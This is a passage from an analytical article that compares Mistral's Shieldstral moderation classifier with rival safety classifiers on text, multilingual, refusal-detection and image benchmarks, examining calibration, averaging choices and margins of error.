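Mistral ran GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B at high reasoning effort, the top of three levels. OpenAI's model card for the base models reports that higher effort generally improves accuracy but lengthens answers and increases delay and cost by a relatively large amount. The setting should therefore raise the OpenAI model's F1, but it also makes Shieldstral look more efficient. Testing the OpenAI model at low effort as well would show how much of its accuracy depends on the extra reasoning.

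The policy text also matters for this model. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for the OpenAI Moderation set and a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat, and reported 82.9% and 79.9%. Mistral reports 84.0% and 79.8% on the same sets, so its setup did not put the model at a disadvantage there. It may have done so on the responses in Aegis 2.0, where Mistral reports 75.2% for OpenAI's model, about ten points below Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5. The gap could come from a policy that didn't match the annotators' taxonomy or from a real weakness of the model.

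Mistral ran Nemotron 3.5 without reasoning on its default categories and with high reasoning effort on custom policies. This follows the intended use, since Nvidia's model card describes reasoning as a feature of the custom-policy mode. But reasoning doesn't clearly help. Nvidia tested the model with and without it on two custom-policy benchmarks, Dynaguardrail and COSA. The mean score over Dynaguardrail's four subjects was 0.88 without reasoning and 0.87 with it. The mean over COSA's five settings was 0.82 without reasoning and 0.83 with it, but individual settings changed much more, with game development rising from 0.72 to 0.83 and film production falling from 0.86 to 0.73. With reasoning off, Nemotron's 91.8% on the adaptability test might have been higher or lower, and its speed would have been much closer to Shieldstral's.

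The fixed threshold of 0.5 applies to Shieldstral and ShieldGemma, the two text classifiers that return scores. Fixing it prevents Mistral from tuning it to the test answers, but 0.5 may suit one model better than the other. Google evaluated ShieldGemma by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and reported it 4.3% ahead of WildGuard. In Alibaba's F1 results for English prompts, WildGuard leads ShieldGemma-9B by 85.8% to 70.4%. The two comparisons use different test sets, so the threshold is only one possible reason for the reversal.

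Mistral's F1 scores for ShieldGemma are even lower than Alibaba's on all ten English splits in the table above, by an average of 8.5 points. The test data is unlikely to be the cause, because the two companies' scores for LlamaGuard-4-12B differ by at most 1.3 points on those splits. The threshold or the wording of the policies is a more likely cause. Mistral's scores for Nemotron 3.5 also agree with Nvidia's to within about a point on seven text splits, though Nvidia's score on RTP-LX prompts is three points higher. ShieldGemma's results are therefore the least reliable in the comparison, but adding 8.5 points to each would still leave it far behind the leading models.

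### Is the score calibrated?

For Shieldstral's score s to be calibrated, as Mistral describes it, the following would have to hold for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(content violates the policy | s = p) = p

In other words, the score equals the share of violations among the items that receive it. A common way to check this is to sort items into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

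ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |v_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total number of items, v_b is the share of items in the bin that are violations, and s_b is the bin's average score. A perfectly calibrated score has an error of 0.

F1 at a single threshold can't replace this check. In the earlier example with an F1 of 81.8%, 90 of the 120 flagged messages were unsafe. If all the flagged messages have a score of 0.75, the score is calibrated for them, because 90/120 is 75%. If they all have a score of 0.99, the classifier is badly overconfident, but its F1 is still 81.8%. An operator who automatically deletes everything above 0.95 and sends the rest to human reviewers would delete none of these messages in the first case and all 120, including 30 harmless ones, in the second.

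The technical report gives F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5 and no measure of calibration. It does use "calibrated" in a looser sense. It describes "calibrated decision boundaries" for each dataset, meaning that the model learns how strict each dataset's annotators were, and it calls one training checkpoint "well-calibrated to standard benchmarks". Both descriptions could fit a model whose scores are poor estimates of probability.

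The model may be reasonably well calibrated on data like its training data, because Mistral trained it with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But other steps could disturb this calibration. Mistral duplicated samples with the answer "yes" to balance the classes and merged several versions of the model. It also removed samples on which a language model disagreed with the original label, which leaves fewer doubtful cases and could push scores towards 0 and 1.

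A calibrated score stops being calibrated when the share of violations changes. Suppose a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, is accurate on data where half the items are violations. On a live service where 5% of items are violations, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If violating and harmless items otherwise look the same as before, the odds at that score fall to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. To treat the score as a probability, operators need to recalibrate it with labelled samples of their own traffic.

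### Models left out of the comparison

Mistral's comparison doesn't include closed commercial moderation services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API. OpenAI describes the classifiers behind that service as fast and cheap to run, which makes them natural competitors for a small model that checks every message. A company choosing between a hosted service and Shieldstral can't tell from Mistral's results which is more accurate.

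OpenAI also has a stronger reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, that it keeps for internal use. In OpenAI's tests, it scored 82.8% on the OpenAI Moderation set and 81.3% on ToxicChat. Shieldstral's scores of 81.4% and 84.1% are in the same range, but the two companies may not have used the same samples or policies.

Leaving out the largest open models probably matters less. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored the same as the 20-billion-parameter version on OpenAI Moderation and 0.6 points lower on ToxicChat. ShieldGemma-27B averaged 70.0% on English prompts in Alibaba's tests, slightly below the 9-billion-parameter version. Including these models would have made the size ratios larger without making the competition on these test sets much harder.

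## Results on public text tests

Mistral's model card gives F1 scores for 15 of the 18 text splits. The table below shows them for Shieldstral and four other models, with the best score in each row in bold. The card also lists ShieldGemma-9B, which never has the best score.

| Split | Shieldstral-3B | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Qwen3Guard-8B | Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | LlamaGuard-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
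| **English prompts** | | | | | |
| WildGuardTest | 88.1 | 87.3 | **88.2** | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| ToxicChat | **84.1** | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 | **86.3** | 71.5 |
| HarmBench | **99.4** | 94.5 | 99.3 | 96.1 | 97.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4 | **84.0** | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| **English responses** | | | | | |
| WildGuardTest | 80.4 | **80.7** | 79.6 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
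| HarmBench | 87.0 | **88.2** | 86.8 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| BeaverTails | 85.0 | 83.8 | **85.9** | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| XSTest | 93.5 | **93.8** | 92.9 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | **87.2** | 75.2 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3GuardTest | 82.9 | **85.0** | 84.2 | 80.0 | 60.6 |
| **Multilingual** | | | | | |
| PolyGuard prompts | **84.6** | 83.0 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 62.1 |
| PolyGuard responses | 78.3 | **80.0** | 78.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |
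| RTP-LX prompts | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | **86.1** | 43.9 |
| RTP-LX completions | 93.5 | 94.6 | 93.9 | **95.9** | 66.5 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard is best on six rows, Shieldstral on four, Nemotron 3.5 on three and Qwen3Guard on two. Several of these margins are tiny. Shieldstral misses first place by 0.1 points on both WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0 prompts.

Shieldstral's English scores are more even than its rivals'. On the 11 English rows, it is never more than 2.6 points behind the best model. The largest gap is 9.3 points for Qwen3Guard, 11.9 for Nemotron 3.5 and 12.0 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. This consistency helps an operator who doesn't know which test set most resembles their own content.

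One of Shieldstral's four wins depends on which models the card includes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a rival classifier, copies many scores from Mistral's charts. It reports that PolyGuard-Qwen-7B scored 85.9% on the PolyGuard prompts in Mistral's own tests, 1.3 points above Shieldstral. The card leaves PolyGuard-Qwen out of this comparison. PolyGuard-Qwen does have an advantage on this test, because its developers trained it on the matching training set.

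### What the tie consists of

The Decoder lists the averages Mistral reported over all 18 splits. The other two columns below are plain averages of the card's English and multilingual rows.

| Model | Reported average, 18 splits | 11 English rows | 4 multilingual rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-3B | 84.9 | 86.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 84.0 | 85.3 | 80.9 |
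| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 83.3 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 69.1 | 72.9 | 56.8 |

Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard have the same overall average, but Shieldstral is 1.7 points ahead on the English rows and 3.7 points behind on the multilingual ones.

The card omits three English splits: Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests and SafeRLHF. On SafeRLHF, Lenin and colleagues give Mistral's scores as 62.0% for Shieldstral and 63.8% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. They also average Mistral's scores over seven English prompt sets, which comes to 88.9% for Shieldstral and 88.1% for OpenAI's model. Five of those seven sets are on the card. Subtracting them leaves Shieldstral's combined score on the other two, Aegis and SimpleSafetyTests:

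7 × 88.9 − (88.1 + 84.1 + 86.2 + 99.4 + 81.4) = 183.1

The same calculation for GPT-OSS-Safeguard gives 186.7, so OpenAI's model is ahead by about 1.8 points per set. Counting every split equally gives full averages of 84.8% for Shieldstral and 84.9% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. These averages match Mistral's figures to within rounding, which indicates that Mistral weighted the splits equally.

The next table adds up the differences between the two models. A plus sign means that Shieldstral is ahead.

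| Splits | Total difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 responses | +12.0 |
| HarmBench prompts | +4.9 |
| ToxicChat | +4.3 |
| The other eight English rows on the card | −2.7 |
| RTP-LX prompts | −13.6 |
| The other three multilingual rows | −1.2 |
| SafeRLHF | −1.8 |
| Aegis and SimpleSafetyTests | −3.6 |
| **All 18 splits** | **−1.7** |

The total difference of 1.7 points averages less than 0.1 points per split over the 18 splits. Shieldstral's large lead on the Aegis 2.0 responses and its large deficit on the RTP-LX prompts nearly cancel out. Leaving out only the Aegis 2.0 responses would put GPT-OSS-Safeguard ahead by 0.8 points on average, and leaving out only the RTP-LX prompts would put Shieldstral ahead by 0.7. Without either, the remaining 16 splits differ by a total of 0.1 points, so the tie doesn't depend on those two results.

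OpenAI's model probably scored low on the Aegis 2.0 responses because of a poorly matched policy rather than a general weakness on responses, since it leads on four of the other five English response rows. If it had scored 85% on the Aegis 2.0 responses, close to the scores of Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5, its overall average would have been about 85.5%.

The comparison also depends on equal weighting, which counts SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, as much as an RTP-LX split with tens of thousands of items. Averaging by test set instead of by split hardly changes the result (84.6% for Shieldstral and 84.8% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard), but giving English and multilingual results half the weight each would put GPT-OSS-Safeguard ahead by about 1.4 points. For an operator whose users all write in English, only the 14 English splits are relevant, and Shieldstral leads on those by 0.9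 points.

SafeRLHF is probably Shieldstral's worst text result. Shieldstral scored 62.0%, while a classifier that flags every item would score 66.7%. Nemotron 3.5 and OmniGuard also scored below that in Mistral's tests, at 63.2% and 64.2%. Leaving the three splits off the card makes Shieldstral look slightly better, because GPT-OSS-Safeguard beats it on them by an average of 1.8 points.

### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

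Shieldstral leads GPT-OSS-Safeguard by an average of 2.5 points on the card's eight splits from test sets that come with a training portion (WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and PolyGuard). On the other seven splits, it trails by an average of 2.3 points. Most of this contrast comes from one extreme result in each group. Without those two results, the average lead is 1.1 points and the average deficit is 0.4.

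Among the English splits without a known training portion, GPT-OSS-Safeguard leads by 0.3 to 2.6 points on OpenAI Moderation, the HarmBench responses, XSTest and Qwen3GuardTest. Shieldstral leads only on the HarmBench prompts, which contain no harmless items.

We would expect this pattern if Shieldstral had learned the habits of particular annotators from its training data. The evidence is weak because each group has few splits and the gaps are small. The policy text could also explain the pattern, since Mistral wrote a separate instruction for each training dataset and may have described those datasets' standards more accurately to Shieldstral than to its rivals. On content from a new source, OpenAI's model may still be slightly better.

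### What 99.4% on HarmBench means

The HarmBench prompts give Shieldstral its highest score. All 239 are harmful by Rao and colleagues' count, so the score converts directly into recall:

R = F1 / (2 − F1)

Shieldstral's share of prompts caught works out to 0.994 / 1.006 ≈ 0.988, or 236 of 239, so it missed three. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's share works out to 0.945 / 1.055 ≈ 0.896, or 214 prompts caught and 25 missed.

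| Model | F1 (%) | Prompts missed, of 239 |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-3B | 99.4 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 97.9 | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 96.1 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 94.5 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50.2 | 159 |

(Qwen3Guard's 99.3% is an average of two modes, so it doesn't correspond to a single number of misses.)

The difference of 22 prompts between Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard is too large to be chance. However, the score doesn't measure false alarms. LlamaGuard-4 comes second in this table despite an overall average of 69.1%, so the test has little to do with general accuracy.

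The reason for OpenAI's 25 misses is also unclear. The set includes requests for copyrighted text, and a model whose policy doesn't mention copyright would be right to let them through. Mistral doesn't publish the policy text or break down the misses by topic.

WildGuardTest better measures how well a classifier recognises harmful requests, because it mixes them with harmless requests that look similar. Shieldstral leads GPT-OSS-Safeguard by 0.8 points on this test, instead of 4.9.

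### How much is sampling error

A test set is a sample of the content its makers could have collected, so another sample of the same size would give slightly different scores. The *Shieldstral* technical report gives no confidence intervals, but readers can estimate them from the class counts.

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful items flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The denominator, D, is also the number of harmful items plus the number of flagged items. If the test items are independent random draws, the standard error of F1 is approximately

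SE = √( F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / D )

and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. The harmless items that a classifier correctly lets through don't appear in the formula. A large test set with few harmful items can therefore give an imprecise F1.

For example, Mistral lists 449 samples for XSTest, but only 78 of the responses are harmful. If Shieldstral also flagged about 78 responses, D is about 156. The standard error is then √(0.935 × 0.065 × 1.065 / 156) ≈ 0.020, or two points, and the margin is about four points either way. BeaverTails has 1,733 harmful responses, and the same calculation gives a margin of 1.3 points.

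The table applies this to the eight mixed English splits with available class counts. For Aegis 2.0, the count comes from Lenin and colleagues, who list 813 responses, 48.5% of them unsafe. The last column is the margin on the difference between the two models, assuming their errors are unrelated.

| Split | Harmful items | Margin on Shieldstral's F1 | Shieldstral minus GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Margin on the difference |
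|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails responses | 1,733 | ±1.3 | +1.2 | ±1.8 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 810 | ±1.7 | +0.8 | ±2.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | ±2.6 | −2.6 | ±3.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 394 | ±2.5 | +12.0 | ±4.2 |
| ToxicChat prompts | 362 | ±2.9 | +4.3 | ±4.3 |
| WildGuardTest responses | 299 | ±3.5 | −0.3 | ±4.9 |
| HarmBench responses | 273 | ±3.0 | −1.2 | ±4.1 |
| XSTest responses | 78 | ±4.0 | −0.3 | ±5.6 |

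Only the gap on the Aegis 2.0 responses is clearly larger than its margin of error. The ToxicChat gap is about equal to its margin, and the other six gaps could easily be noise.

The margins in the last column are probably too wide. Both models judged the same items, and items that are hard for one are often hard for the other, so some of the luck in the sample affects both scores equally. If the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the margins would shrink by about 30%. Shieldstral's lead on ToxicChat would then be clear, and its deficit on OpenAI Moderation would be borderline. The other five small gaps would still be within their margins. Mistral could settle this by publishing each model's verdict on each item.

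XSTest has only 78 harmful responses, few enough that each model's errors can be worked out from its F1 score. Shieldstral's 93.5% is possible only with six misses and four false alarms. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 93.8% requires either two misses and eight false alarms or three and seven. Both models therefore made ten mistakes, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 0.3-point lead comes entirely from the mix of misses and false alarms. An operator more worried about missed harm would prefer GPT-OSS-Safeguard here, and one more worried about false alarms would prefer Shieldstral.

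Some of Shieldstral's leads over the other models are much more secure. It beats Qwen3Guard by 8.5 points on ToxicChat and 6.7 on OpenAI Moderation, both well outside the margin, although Qwen3Guard's scores on these tests depend heavily on how Mistral averaged its two modes. Shieldstral leads Nemotron 3.5 by 11.9 and 6.7 points on the same two tests. It also leads LlamaGuard-4 by more than seven points on every test except XSTest and the two HarmBench splits.

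PolyGuard's 17 language versions consist mostly of translations of the same conversations, so a model that misclassifies a prompt in English may well misclassify it in Dutch and Swedish too. The margin of error on the difference between Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the prompts would be about 0.7 points if all 29,240 samples were independent, and about 2.8 points if the translations added no information. Shieldstral's lead of 1.6 points lies between the two, so it is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

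The choice of test sets adds more uncertainty than the choice of items within them. Across the card's 15 rows, Shieldstral's average lead is 0.2 points over GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 1.4 points over Qwen3Guard. If we treat the rows as a random sample of possible tests, the margins of error are about 2.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. These margins are rough because the rows are not a random sample and several come from related sources. Even so, the public text tests can't establish an order among the leading models, though all of them are clearly ahead of LlamaGuard-4.

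### Results by language

The appendix to *Shieldstral* breaks down the combined PolyGuard and RTP-LX results by language, with separate rows for ten languages and the rest grouped under "Others". Mistral's list of 12 supported languages includes all of those ten except Indonesian.

| Language | Shieldstral, prompts | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, prompts | Nemotron 3.5, prompts | Shieldstral, responses | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, responses |
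|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Spanish | 86.8 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Italian | 85.9 | 86.3 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| French | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Russian | 84.4 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Chinese | 83.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| Japanese | 83.0 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 88.0 |
| Korean | 81.2 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
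| Arabic | 77.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 88.6 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Others | 68.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 88.5 | 90.3 |

On English prompts, Shieldstral ties with WildGuard for the highest score among the ten models in the breakdown. It scores close to GPT-OSS-Safeguard in Spanish, Italian and French, but trails it by two to four points in Japanese, Chinese and Korean, six in Arabic, and 23 in Indonesian.

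Shieldstral averages 83.5% on prompts in the eight supported non-English languages that have their own row in the results table, compared with 85.9% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Shieldstral's 13.6-point deficit on the RTP-LX prompts therefore comes largely from languages that Mistral doesn't claim to support. PolyGuard-Qwen scores highest on these eight languages, at 87.4%, but it has a built-in advantage on half of the test material.

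Arabic is the main exception, because Mistral does list it as supported. Four other models beat Shieldstral on Arabic prompts, including both of Nvidia's and the specialised PolyGuard-Qwen. The appendix reports weak results on prompts in Arabic, Indonesian and other languages with little training data. Mistral says in its announcement that it is still working on multilingual coverage.

Shieldstral also supports German, Dutch and Portuguese, but their results appear only under "Others", together with unsupported languages such as Czech, Hindi, Thai, Polish and Swedish. The 68.7% score for that group could combine good results in German with very poor ones in Thai, or middling results in both. A company that moderates German text can't tell from the published figures how well Shieldstral would do.

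### The drop in Indonesian

Indonesian isn't one of the 17 languages listed in *PolyGuard*, so its score comes from RTP-LX alone and isn't directly comparable with the others. Shieldstral averages only 70.3% on the RTP-LX prompts, so part of the apparent gap between Indonesian and, say, Italian could come from the test rather than the language.

A classifier could also do badly on RTP-LX simply because its definition of harm differs from the test's narrow one. Lenin and colleagues left RTP-LX out of their own evaluation because their taxonomy treats a rude but otherwise harmless response as safe.

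That explanation doesn't fit Shieldstral's results in English. PolyGuard's English prompts are nearly the same items as those in WildGuardTest, on which Shieldstral scored 88.1%. To reach 91.4% on the two English sets combined, it must have scored even higher on the English part of RTP-LX. On RTP-LX, Shieldstral's F1 therefore falls by at least 36 points between English and Indonesian, while the same reasoning gives a fall of only around ten points for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The instructions and the definition of toxicity work well for Shieldstral in English, so the problem is most likely the language itself.

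The errors are probably misses rather than false alarms. RTP-LX appears to contain mostly toxic text, so low precision is unlikely. If Shieldstral's precision on the Indonesian prompts was 80% or higher, an F1 of 55.5% implies that it caught about 38% to 43% of the toxic ones. An Indonesian service using Shieldstral at the standard threshold would then let most abusive prompts through. A lower threshold might help, but Mistral publishes results only for 0.5.

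### Why responses hold up better

Scores on responses vary much less, from 82.8% in Chinese to 94.1% in Indonesian. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is no more than 1.8 points ahead of Shieldstral in any row. This might suggest that Shieldstral handles other languages well when given a full exchange instead of a short prompt.

On PolyGuard, Shieldstral does worse on responses (78.3%) than on prompts (84.6%), but on RTP-LX it does far better on completions (93.5%) than on prompts (70.3%). The strong response scores in the language breakdown are therefore due in large part to the RTP-LX completions, which seem to be an easy test. WildGuard, whose harm detection is poor in many languages other than English, scores 41.8% on Indonesian prompts and 84.6% on Indonesian completions, and ShieldGemma scores 44.7% and 80.6%.

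A likely reason is that most of the completions are toxic, so a classifier can get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. If 80% of the items were toxic, for example, flagging all of them would score 88.9%. The completions may also contain more obvious abuse than the prompts. Either way, the 94.1% in Indonesian is weak evidence that Shieldstral classifies Indonesian responses accurately. Operators would learn more by testing it on a sample that includes many harmless responses.

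### Refusal detection

Mistral tested five models on refusal detection, which doesn't count towards the 84.9% average. The task is mostly useful for measuring whether a chatbot refuses too often. A harm label can't show this, because the response to an innocent question is usually harmless whether the chatbot answers or declines.

| Model | F1 on WildGuardTest (%) | F1 on XSTest (%) | F1 on PolyGuard (%) |
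|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | **93.9** | **94.9** | **92.3** |
| Shieldstral-3B | 90.3 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90.1 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 88.6 | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard leads on all three sets. Its 0.3-point lead on XSTest is far too small to be meaningful, since the set has only 178 refusals. On WildGuardTest, which has about 600 refusals, the gap is 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3. If each model flagged roughly as many refusals as there are, Shieldstral made about 116 mistakes on that set and GPT-OSS-Safeguard about 73. The 2.8-point gap on PolyGuard is also slightly larger than its margin of error, even if the translations add no information.

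Mistral's announcement says that Shieldstral matches or outperforms models up to seven times its size in areas including refusal detection. The results support this on XSTest, but on the other two sets Shieldstral scores below the only model of that size. It also has little advantage over the smaller models. It beats Qwen3Guard by 0.2 points on two of the sets and by 2.0 on XSTest, and it trails WildGuard, a model from 2024, by 0.1 on PolyGuard.

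WildGuard's result also suggests that refusals are easier than harm to recognise across languages, since the same model scored only 65.3% for harmful responses on PolyGuard in Mistral's tests. Refusals tend to use a few stock phrases, but when Rao and colleagues tried a simple list of them, such as "I'm sorry, but", it scored only 66.3% on WildGuardTest and 71.0% on XSTest. GPT-4 scored 92.4% and 98.1% in the same study, so on XSTest a general-purpose model from 2024 did better than any of the five classifiers that Mistral tested.

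## Results on images and on images with text

Mistral tested Shieldstral on three image sets: VLGuard, UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard. Far less public test material exists for images than for text, so each set has a large effect on the reported average.

### The three image test sets

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) created the VLGuard dataset in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* to train and test chatbots that accept images. They took the images from five existing datasets, which cover private photos, hateful memes, harmful political memes, harmful objects and bad advertisements. GPT-4 with vision wrote instructions for each image, such as a question about the picture. Each safe image has one safe and one unsafe instruction, and each unsafe image has a single instruction. The test portion has 1,000 images, 558 safe and 442 unsafe.

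In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared image filters on real and AI-generated pictures. They used 158 search phrases to find 12,932 possibly unsafe images in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Three of the researchers labelled the images under OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL-E. The policy's 11 categories include sex, violence and hate, but also political content, health and spam. The researchers dropped images they couldn't classify, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. Agreement between the labellers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, slightly lower than for any of the WildGuardTest labels.

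*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduces the LlavaGuard test set and a family of classifiers of the same name. The images come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a research collection, and from Google and Bing searches. Human annotators sorted them into nine safety categories, plus one for images that raise no safety concern. The dataset also includes "policy exceptions", for which the researchers took an unsafe image, changed the written policy to allow that type of content, and switched the label to safe.

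The official LlavaGuard test set has 824 items, but Mistral used 720 because it could not obtain some of the images. This makes its scores hard to compare with those reported elsewhere, though Mistral presumably tested all the classifiers in its comparison on the same 720 samples.

| Test set | Samples Mistral used | Input | Share unsafe in the original set | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
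| VLGuard | 1,000 | Image with text | 44.2% | 61.3% |
| UnsafeBench | 2,037 | Image | 39.9% | 57.0% |
| LlavaGuard | 720 | Image | 43.7% | 60.8% |

(The VLGuard share counts images, not image-text pairs. The LlavaGuard share is an inference from the precision, recall and accuracy that Helff and colleagues report, which fit a test of 360 unsafe and 464 safe items.)

### The image rivals and their scores

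The image results include five other classifiers. LlamaGuard-4 and Nemotron 3.5 were also in the text comparison. OmniGuard-7B, from 2025, accepts several kinds of input and, like OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, reasons before it gives a label. *Shieldstral* lists OmniGuard-7B as having a fixed policy. ShieldGemma-2-4B, also from 2025, is Google's image-only successor to ShieldGemma and returns a score.

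LlavaGuard-7B is missing from Mistral's list of ten competing models, although its scores appear in the results. It gives a safety rating, a category and a short explanation for each image, and operators can edit its policy. This makes it more similar to Shieldstral than OmniGuard is.

| Model | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard | Mean | Mean without VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-3B | **97.7** | **81.8** | 72.0 | **83.8** | **76.9** |
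| OmniGuard-7B | 88.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 84.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 68.9 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 69.5 | 63.9 | **81.4** | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | 61.3 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 59.9 | 30.8 | 21.9 | 37.5 | 26.4 |

Shieldstral beats OmniGuard by 9.2 points on both VLGuard and UnsafeBench. The method used earlier for the text tests gives margins of error of roughly 2.4 and 3.2 points for these gaps, so sampling error can't explain them. On the LlavaGuard test, Shieldstral's 0.3-point lead over OmniGuard is meaningless because the margin of error is more than five points. LlavaGuard-7B's 9.4-point lead on the same test is well outside its margin of error.

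If the average weighted every sample equally, instead of every dataset, Shieldstral would score 84.2% and OmniGuard 76.7%, a slightly wider lead. Leaving out VLGuard, Shieldstral's best dataset, reduces its lead to a little over four points and moves LlavaGuard-7B into second place.

These results are much stronger than the tie on text. Shieldstral is both more accurate than OmniGuard here and faster, since it has less than half the parameters and answers with a single token. The weakest rivals are poor comparisons, however, because LlamaGuard-4 scores below the flag-everything baseline on all three sets and ShieldGemma-2 doesn't exceed it on any of them.

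### Does the record cover images with text?

Mistral claims a new high score for both images and image-text pairs, but the claim about image-text pairs is based only on VLGuard. That is the only benchmark Mistral lists as having a prompt. UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard consist of images without prompts.

VLGuard could be a good test of joint judgment, because the same safe image appears with a safe and an unsafe instruction. A classifier that ignores the text must give both pairs the same answer and get one of them wrong. The full test portion has 558 × 2 + 442 = 1,558 pairs, but Mistral lists 1,000 samples, the same as the number of images. Mistral doesn't explain which instructions it used, and the choice makes a large difference:

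- With only the safe instructions for safe images, there are 442 unsafe and 558 safe samples. The label then depends entirely on the image, and a classifier could score 100% without reading the text.
- With only the unsafe instructions for safe images, all 1,000 samples are unsafe. False alarms are then impossible, as in the HarmBench prompts.
- With a mixture of the two, the test would need some joint judgment, but how much depends on the mixture.

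In the first case, a classifier that flagged everything would score 61.3%, which is exactly ShieldGemma-2's score. This is slight evidence for the first case, though the match may be a coincidence. If the first case is right, and each model flags about as many samples as are unsafe, Shieldstral made about 20 mistakes on VLGuard and OmniGuard made about 100. That is an excellent result for recognising harmful images, but it would not be evidence that Shieldstral can combine an image with a question.

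Some images and text are harmful only in combination. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, give the example of a user who asks where the elevator is and attaches a picture of a building on fire. The question is harmless and the picture breaks no content policy, but directions to the elevator could get the user killed. According to *Shieldstral*, the model's training labels mark an image with text as "unsafe" if either part is unsafe, so they don't adequately cover harm that arises only from the combination.

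### Why classifiers built for conversations struggle

LlamaGuard-4 and Nemotron 3.5 classify user requests and assistant replies. Mistral attributes their weaker results on images without accompanying text to this conversational approach. A photograph of a Nazi symbol, for example, contains no request, so a classifier that looks for harmful requests may not flag it. Image moderation requires assessing whether the picture itself is acceptable.

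Helff and colleagues found an extreme case in an earlier Meta model, Llama Guard 3 Vision. On their test, it had 100% precision but detected only about two of the 360 unsafe images, a recall of 0.56%.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested many more image classifiers in August 2026, the month Shieldstral was released. It did not include Shieldstral, but its results can be used to check Mistral's explanation directly. It used three tests of images with a user's request (VLGuard, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL) and two of images alone (LlavaGuard and HarmImageTest). The table gives the mean F1 for each group.

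| Model | Images with a request | Bare images |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 87.6 | 70.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 86.8 | 64.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 82.8 | 46.3 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 55.7 | 22.4 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 53.6 | 70.7 |

Most models do worse on images without text, so those tests are probably harder. But Nemotron 3.5 loses about 37 points and LlamaGuard-4 about 33, compared with 18 for SafeAtlas Guard-8B. LlavaGuard-7B, which Helff and colleagues trained to judge images, improves by 17 points. This pattern fits Mistral's explanation well.

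Mistral's own scores support the explanation for LlamaGuard-4 but not for Nemotron 3.5. LlamaGuard-4's mean on the two bare-image sets is 34 points below its VLGuard score. Nemotron's drop is 15 points, slightly less than OmniGuard's and five points less than Shieldstral's. On the LlavaGuard test, Mistral reports 70.0% for Nemotron, while Wang and colleagues report 43.0%. Different images can hardly explain the 27-point gap. The instructions given with each image are a more likely cause. If so, changing the prompt can fix much of the weakness.

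### What LlavaGuard-7B's home win suggests

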